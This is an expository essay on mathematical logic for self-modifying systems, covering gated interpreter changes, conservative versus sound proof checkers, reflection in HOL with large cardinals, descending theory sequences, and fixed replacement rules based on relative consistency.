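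Earlier programming languages let programs rewrite the rules they ran by, and such programs were very hard to reason about. Amin thinks this can change, because checking large formal proofs has become practical and language models can write proofs along with the changes they suggest.

Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The gate requires a proof, checked by Lean, that the modified interpreter is a conservative extension of the original. Here, that means the change adds to what the interpreter can do without altering its existing results. One accepted change lets programs use a number as if it were a function, so (2 3 4) now multiplies the three numbers and gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The gate's own requirements can change too, but only through another gate one level up.

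The example is small, and it changes how programs run but not the axioms used to check the proofs. Amin does list new axioms among the changes that a gate might examine, and says the theory of repeated changes of this kind is an open problem.

### Should a new checker be conservative or sound?

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) suggested building an extensible version of HOL that would require a new checker to be sound, meaning that whatever it accepts is true. Milawa instead requires a new checker to be conservative, meaning that it accepts only what the old one could prove. They proposed comparing the two rules in practice.

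Proving that a checker is sound can take less work than proving that it is conservative by Davis's method. Suppose a checker accepts a formula of propositional logic if every row of its truth table is true. To show that it is conservative, we have to write a function that turns each successful truth table into a proof in the old system, and verify that function. To show that it is sound, we only have to show that the table computes truth values correctly. Harrison preferred a proof based on models in 2006 for a similar reason. The rules for renaming variables are complicated even to state precisely, but the effect of renaming on a formula's meaning is simple to describe.

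A proof based on models can also justify changes that Milawa's switch command does not cover. Normally the kernel accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that the function always returns a value. Myreen and Davis proved that the kernel could safely skip this requirement for functions that call themselves only as their last action. They did not add this change to the kernel, because Milawa might then run forever, and the theorem about Jitawa applies only when Milawa stops.

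We can also compare the rules by which checkers they allow, and we can partly do this without an experiment. The following argument is derived from the earlier results, but Fallenstein and Kumar do not give it. Suppose that T proves, for every sentence φ, that if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ. If the checker accepts a proof of some φ, T can prove that it does, since this is a mechanical check, so T proves φ. Any checker that T can prove sound is therefore conservative over T.

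A checker can be conservative over a theory T even if T cannot prove it sound. T's own checker is an example, since it is trivially conservative over T, but by Löb's theorem a consistent T cannot prove it sound. If soundness must be proved in the same theory used to judge conservativity, then requiring a soundness proof instead of conservativity excludes some checkers and lets in no new ones.

A rule that requires soundness can allow more changes than one that requires conservativity, if the designer adds an assumption. Suppose the old checker uses HOL and the new one uses HOL plus the axiom Con(HOL). If HOL is consistent, the new checker is not conservative over HOL. But with Harrison's axiom about large sets, one can prove that HOL has a model with the ordinary whole numbers in which Con(HOL) is true. A prover that accepts soundness proofs based on Harrison's axiom could therefore adopt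 Con(HOL). If HOL's theorems are true, HOL alone cannot justify this change under either rule.

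## Can the check be repeated over many generations?

An extra axiom such as Harrison's can justify one replacement. The new version may later try to replace itself too, and if every approval depends on an axiom that the next version lacks, the replacements must eventually stop. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Kumar, implements a way to continue indefinitely using proofs that models exist, but it needs strong assumptions about infinite sets. A rule based on relative consistency needs much weaker assumptions but guarantees less.

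### Inner and outer HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar work with two copies of the same logic. Outer HOL is the logic of the prover HOL4, in which they prove their theorems. Inner HOL is the formal description of HOL that Kumar and colleagues had already written in HOL4, in which formulas and proofs are objects one can reason about. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted theorems in outer HOL of the form

if inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ.

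Kumar and colleagues' soundness theorem implies that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. To conclude φ itself, one also needs a model in which ⌜φ⌝ means what φ means outside inner HOL.

The objects of this model come from a type μ, which has to be very large. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that its size is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Such a cardinal is uncountable, larger than the power set of any smaller set, and larger than the union of any smaller collection of smaller sets. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove that one exists, because a strongly inaccessible cardinal yields a model of ZFC. A model of HOL needs less than this, but set theorists have long studied inaccessible cardinals, which gives some reason to trust the assumption.

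The objects of μ act as sets, each with fewer members than μ has objects. Fallenstein and Kumar match the members of every other type in outer HOL one to one with the members of some set in μ. For a given formula, a program then proves that the inner formula has the same value in the model as the outer formula has outside it. The program starts with the parts of the formula and works up to the whole. For example, it shows that the inner expression for "the number after x" stands for the object matched with the number after x.

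The result is a reflection theorem for each φ that does not mention μ:

if μ is strongly inaccessible and larger than the type of individuals, and inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ.

The theorem holds even when φ is false, in which case it means that inner HOL does not prove φ. It also covers claims that something will happen, such as "at some step the pump starts", for which consistency alone was not enough.

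### Why the reflection theorem does not work inside itself

Suppose version 0 of a system installs version 1 because inner HOL proves that version 1 is safe. If version 1 may install version 2 on the same grounds, the proof about version 1 must also show that installing version 2 is safe, so it would have to use the reflection theorem inside inner HOL. But the theorem assumes an inaccessible cardinal, and inner HOL has only the ordinary axioms of HOL.

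We could try to write the assumption into the formula, taking φ to be "if μ is strongly inaccessible, then ψ". Because this φ mentions μ, the program would have to assume that μ is smaller than itself. Using a different type ν in φ avoids the problem, but the theorem in outer HOL then assumes two inaccessible cardinals, ν and a larger μ, while the proof in inner HOL is allowed to assume only one.

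Because of the Löbian obstacle, outer HOL always needs a stronger assumption than inner HOL.

### One inaccessible cardinal for each update

Fallenstein and Kumar therefore count the cardinals. They define a statement LCA(t) about the type μ (the letters stand for "large-cardinal assumption"):

- LCA(0) says that μ is at least as large as the type of individuals.
- LCA(t + 1) says that μ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset for which LCA(t) holds.

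LCA(t) thus assumes t inaccessible cardinals, one inside another. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. Safe(t, v) means that version v, and whatever versions it allows to replace it, behave safely for t updates. Version 0 installs a new version v only if it receives a proof in HOL of

∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)).

We want to show Safe(t, v₀) for every t, where v₀ is version 0.

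For t = 0, it is enough to verify that version 0 does not overwrite the file before its replacement, and this verification uses no inaccessible cardinal.

For t = 1, we also need Safe(0, v₁) for every version v₁ that version 0 would install. Assume LCA(1). The inaccessible cardinal provides a model of inner HOL in which LCA(0) is true. Version 0 has checked a proof that, for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v₁), so Safe(0, v₁) is true in the model. Since Safe means the same in the model as outside it, Safe(0, v₁) is also true outside the model.

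For t = 2, we need Safe(1, v₁). Assume LCA(2). The larger cardinal provides a model of inner HOL in which the smaller one still exists, so LCA(1) is true there. Version 0 checked a proof that LCA(1) implies Safe(1, v₁), so Safe(1, v₁) follows. That proof repeats the case t = 1 with version 1 in place of version 0, and it can use the one remaining cardinal to justify version 1's check on version 2.

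For two updates, version 0 needs two cardinals, version 1 needs one, and version 2 needs none. But the proof that each version checks covers every t, so nobody has to decide in advance how many updates there will be. Version 1 may use a different replacement mechanism from version 0 if the proof covers it.

Fallenstein and Kumar call this technique model polymorphism because it uses a slightly different model for each t. MIRI credits the technique to the report *Vingean Reflection* and says that implementing it revealed difficulties that were not obvious from the earlier theory. The most important difficulty came from HOL's type variables, which let a single constant have a separate meaning at each of infinitely many types.

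To conclude Safe(t, v₀) for every t, the designer has to assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this assumption holds in a model of HOL constructible in ZFC plus the axiom that a Mahlo cardinal exists. A Mahlo cardinal κ is strongly inaccessible and has κ strongly inaccessible cardinals below it, though the usual definition requires more. By the definition of LCA, a strongly inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it is enough.

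The technique still does not guarantee that the pump will start. Suppose we replace Safe(t, v) by "if there are at most t updates, the pump starts". A system in which every version leaves the pump to its successor satisfies this for every t, because it never stops updating, yet the pump never starts. (This example adapts Fallenstein and Soares's button to model polymorphism.)

### Theories that get weaker at every step

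Earlier proposals gave each successor a weaker theory than its parent's, so the agent that started from T7 could rewrite itself only seven times. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates this limit with a story about a mathematician who proves a theorem by citing her advisor's proof, which cites a proof by the advisor's advisor, and so on forever. According to the paper, each advisor would need a weaker theory than the student, so the chain would have to end.

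However, some sequences of ever weaker theories continue forever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered theories whose axioms include the claim that every theorem of the next theory in the sequence is true. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that such definitions determine a sequence of theories, even though they look circular because each theory refers to the next. According to Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, the theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence are consistent but prove false sentences.

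Fallenstein's note, which describes joint work with Paul Christiano, gives a sequence whose theorems are all true, assuming that ZFC is consistent. Let Uₙ be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Con(Uₙ₊₁).

For each particular n, Peano arithmetic can check that n codes no such proof, so Uₙ proves Con(Uₙ₊₁). To show that U₀ is consistent, first argue in ZFC:

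1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction.
2. The axiom that Uₙ adds then has a false condition, so Uₙ has the same theorems as Peano arithmetic.
3. It follows that Uₙ₋₁ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic plus Con(PA), that Uₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of this theory, and so on up to U₀.
4. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so U₀ is consistent.

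ZFC therefore proves that if U₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent. If U₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that it is, by Σ1-completeness, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, U₀ is too. The other theories are then also consistent, because if Uₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Uₙ would prove both that and Con(Uₙ₊₁), so Uₙ would be inconsistent too.

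An agent that uses Uₙ can thus rely in advance on every Π1 claim of a successor that uses Uₙ₊₁, and the same holds for every later generation and its successor. Each theory proves less than the one before, but Fallenstein shows that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

The agent can confirm each step of such a sequence separately, but it cannot always confirm that the sequence continues. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) records a theorem on this by Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. There are computable sequences of true theories in which each theory proves that the next is consistent. But if the theories are consistent and contain Peano arithmetic, Peano arithmetic cannot prove the general statement that each theory proves that the next is consistent.

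What each theory in such a sequence can prove about the next is also limited. There is a computable sequence of theories whose Σ1 theorems are true, in which each theory proves that the next theory's Σ1 theorems are true. Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem of Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh that no such sequence exists for Σ2 sentences, such as "from some step on, the pump stays on".

Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) observe in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* that all known examples of endless sequences use artificial theories. An agent whose successors must use weaker theories would therefore have to replace the usual foundations of mathematics with theories designed to make the sequence work. Model polymorphism avoids this because every generation uses ordinary HOL.

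### A replacement rule that never changes

Fallenstein and Kumar also describe a simpler design. The system requires a proof that the new version is safe until it is itself replaced, and checks that the new version keeps the same replacement mechanism, including the proof checker. The designer then has to justify reflection for the checker's logic only once. For HOL, one inaccessible cardinal is enough for any number of updates.

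We can use the same idea for changes of axioms, with a weak checking theory W in place of HOL. (The rule below and the proof that it works combine the cited theorems. Fallenstein and Kumar apply their fixed mechanism to proofs of safety, not to relative consistency.) An agent that reasons in Tₙ may install a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁ only if

- someone supplies a proof in W of Con(Tₙ) → Con(Tₙ₊₁);
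- the axioms of Tₙ₊₁ include those of Robinson arithmetic, with the arithmetical symbols used as before;
- the successor contains the same replacement rule and the same proof checker for W.

A certificate that Tₙ interprets Tₙ₊₁ supplies the proof in W. So does a proof in W that Tₙ₊₁ is conservative over Tₙ for a class of sentences containing 0 ≠ 0.

Once a chain of replacements has happened, an observer can join its proofs together. If W proves Con(T₀) → Con(T₁) and Con(T₁) → Con(T₂), it also proves Con(T₀) → Con(T₂), and likewise for a thousand steps. But before the first replacement nobody knows which theories will follow, so the original agent needs a general argument about every chain that the rule allows. This requires a reflection principle for W:

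∀x ∀y (Prov_W(⌜Con(x) → Con(y)⌝) → (Con(x) → Con(y))).

Here x and y code the programs that test for the axioms of two theories. Suppose T₀ proves this principle and has induction for Π1 formulas. It can then argue as follows:

1. Assume Con(T₀), and let T₀, T₁, ..., Tₙ be any chain of theories that the rule allows.
2. For each step from Tᵢ to Tᵢ₊₁, some proof in W shows that Con(Tᵢ) → Con(Tᵢ₊₁). By reflection, this implication is true.
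3. So if Tᵢ is consistent, Tᵢ₊₁ is too. By induction on i, every theory in the chain is consistent.

The induction uses the Π1 formula "Tᵢ is consistent", so T₀ proves that if T₀ is consistent, then so is every descendant's theory. Each of these theories contains Robinson arithmetic, so if it is consistent, its Π1 theorems are true. Therefore, if T₀ is consistent and any descendant proves that the valve never opens, it never will.

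Unlike the tiling agent, each agent in the chain only checks a proof in W and compares two pieces of code. It doesn't have to prove that its own theory, or its successor's, is consistent.

### Which theories prove reflection for W?

If W is elementary arithmetic, T₀ can be any theory that contains IΣ1, because IΣ1 proves reflection for Σ2 formulas over elementary arithmetic. This follows from a theorem of Daniel Leivant and Lev Beklemishev, stated in *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (Cordón–Franco, Fernández–Duque and colleagues, 2014). For every n ≥ 1, the theory with induction for Σₙ formulas has the same theorems as elementary arithmetic plus its reflection principle for Σₙ₊₁ formulas.

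The formula Con(x) → Con(y) is equivalent to

for every q there is a p such that p codes a contradiction in x or q does not code a contradiction in y.

This is a Π2 formula. According to Łełyk and Walsh, if a theory contains elementary arithmetic, its Π2 theorems are all true exactly when its Σ1 theorems are all true, and elementary arithmetic proves this equivalence. Every Σ1 formula is also Σ2, so reflection for Σ2 formulas is more than the argument requires. IΣ1 also has induction for Π1 formulas, which is the last requirement.

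Frittaion (2022), in *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic*, sketches why reflection and induction imply each other. Take any formula φ. For each number n, pure logic proves that if φ holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, then φ holds of n, by applying the second assumption n times. Elementary arithmetic can prove that such a proof exists for every n, and reflection turns this into induction for φ. For the converse, suppose that elementary arithmetic proves φ, and remove the detours from the proof. Every remaining formula is a part of φ or of the axioms, so one formula can define truth for all of them. Induction then shows that each line of the proof is true.

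To move to Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB), an agent needs a stronger W, such as primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). Cordón-Franco and colleagues cite a theorem of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that PRA plus reflection for all formulas over PRA is equivalent to Peano arithmetic. The argument then works for any T₀ that contains Peano arithmetic.

For example, let W be PRA and T₀ be ZF. The agent could first add V = L. Its successor could then move to GB plus V = L, since Shoenfield's proof also applies when both theories have the same extra axiom about sets. The next version could move to ZF plus the negation of the continuum hypothesis, because GB contains ZF and PRA proves that this theory is consistent if ZF is. The last theory contradicts the two before it, but everything any of them proves about the valve is still true if ZF is consistent.

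### The price of a fixed rule

The designer has to assume Con(T₀), because T₀ cannot prove it, and has to trust W, at least when W proves that one theory's consistency implies another's. For a T₀ such as ZF and a W such as elementary arithmetic, these assumptions are together much weaker than assuming LCA(t) for every t, and later generations don't have to add any more.

The drawback is that the theories never gain consistency strength. Suppose a descendant's theory Tₙ contains W and proves Con(T₀). W proves Con(T₀) → Con(Tₙ), so Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ) and is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, an agent that starts from ZF can therefore never add Con(ZF) or an axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

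The rule also limits which safety claims the descendants can prove. If Tₙ proves that the valve never opens, W can verify that proof. W plus Con(T₀) proves that Tₙ is consistent, so it also proves that the valve never opens. Every Π1 theorem of every descendant is therefore a theorem of W plus Con(T₀).

The parent may still be unable to prove some of these theorems. In 1936 Barkley Rosser constructed a Π1 sentence R that, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes. Elementary arithmetic proves that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is Peano arithmetic with R added. The rule therefore lets an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic adopt R, which is true if Peano arithmetic is consistent. A rule that required an interpretation in the parent's theory would not allow this, because by the theorem on reflexive parents, Peano arithmetic can interpret the theory with R added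 only if it already proves R.

The rule does not protect against false claims that something will happen. It lets an agent move from Peano arithmetic to Peano arithmetic plus ¬Con(PA), and an agent using that theory waits forever for the pump.

This successor also shows why W must not change along with the agent's theory. Suppose each version checked certificates in its own theory instead of W. Let T₁ be Peano arithmetic plus ¬Con(PA). T₁ contains Peano arithmetic, so T₁ proves that T₁ itself is inconsistent. It therefore proves

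Con(T₁) → Con(S)

for every theory S, because the premise is false according to T₁. The agent could then accept an inconsistent S, which "proves" that the valve never opens whether or not it does. Two replacements would be enough to lose the guarantee.

### What happens when successors can rewrite the rule

A successor might use a stronger checking theory W′, perhaps because some relative consistency results cannot be proved in W. Suppose the rule allowed this change whenever W proves the reflection principle for W′. Let W be elementary arithmetic and let W′ contain W. Let L be a theory with only the axioms of logic, and let X be a theory whose only axiom is 0 ≠ 0.

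1. W proves Con(L), because every theorem of pure logic is true in a structure with a single object. It also proves that X is inconsistent.
2. So W refutes Con(L) → Con(X).
3. By the reflection principle, W proves that W′ does not prove Con(L) → Con(X).
4. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so W proves Con(W′).

Because W′ contains W, the Löbian obstacle implies that W is inconsistent if it approves W′ by proof. A consistent W therefore cannot approve a stronger checking theory this way, or even itself. The fixed rule lets a successor keep W only because comparing the code does not require a proof about W.

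The agent could try to judge W′ in its current theory Tₙ, which may be much stronger than W, but this is not always safe. It works for an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic and wants to keep using elementary arithmetic. In general, though, the rule guarantees only that the descendants' Π1 theorems are true. The reflection principle for W′ is not a Π1 sentence, so Tₙ may prove it even when it is false. For example, Peano arithmetic plus ¬Con(PA) proves reflection for elementary arithmetic plus ¬Con(PA). If the agent adopted elementary arithmetic plus ¬Con(PA) as W′, it could again accept any successor.

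Some changes to the checker are harmless. For example, the agent can use the stricter version of Milawa's rule, with W as the theory, to replace the program that checks proofs in W with a faster one. If W is consistent, the new program accepts only theorems of W.

The agent can also change W itself if a second rule, which never changes, controls the first. The two rules then work like neighbouring gates in Amin's design. If the upper gate uses IΣ1 and accepts a new W′ when IΣ1 proves the reflection principle for W′, the lower gate could move from elementary arithmetic to the theory that Pakhomov and Walsh call EA⁺. This theory adds the axiom that stacks of exponentials of any height have a value. They describe it as the weakest extension of elementary arithmetic that proves that detours can be removed from any proof. Shoenfield's argument for GB depends on that step.

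An agent that starts from Peano arithmetic can justify both gates. Let σ be the conjunction of IΣ1's finitely many axioms. If IΣ1 proves φ, elementary arithmetic proves σ → φ. Peano arithmetic proves both σ and the reflection principle for elementary arithmetic, so it can derive φ. The agent can therefore rely on the upper gate's proofs that a new W′ meets the reflection principle, and the earlier induction still works with a different checking theory at each step.

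Further gates could use induction for Σ2 formulas, then Σ3, and so on, and the same reasoning in Peano arithmetic covers any fixed number of them. The top gate still cannot change. (This construction applies the theorem of Leivant and Beklemishev to Amin's design.)
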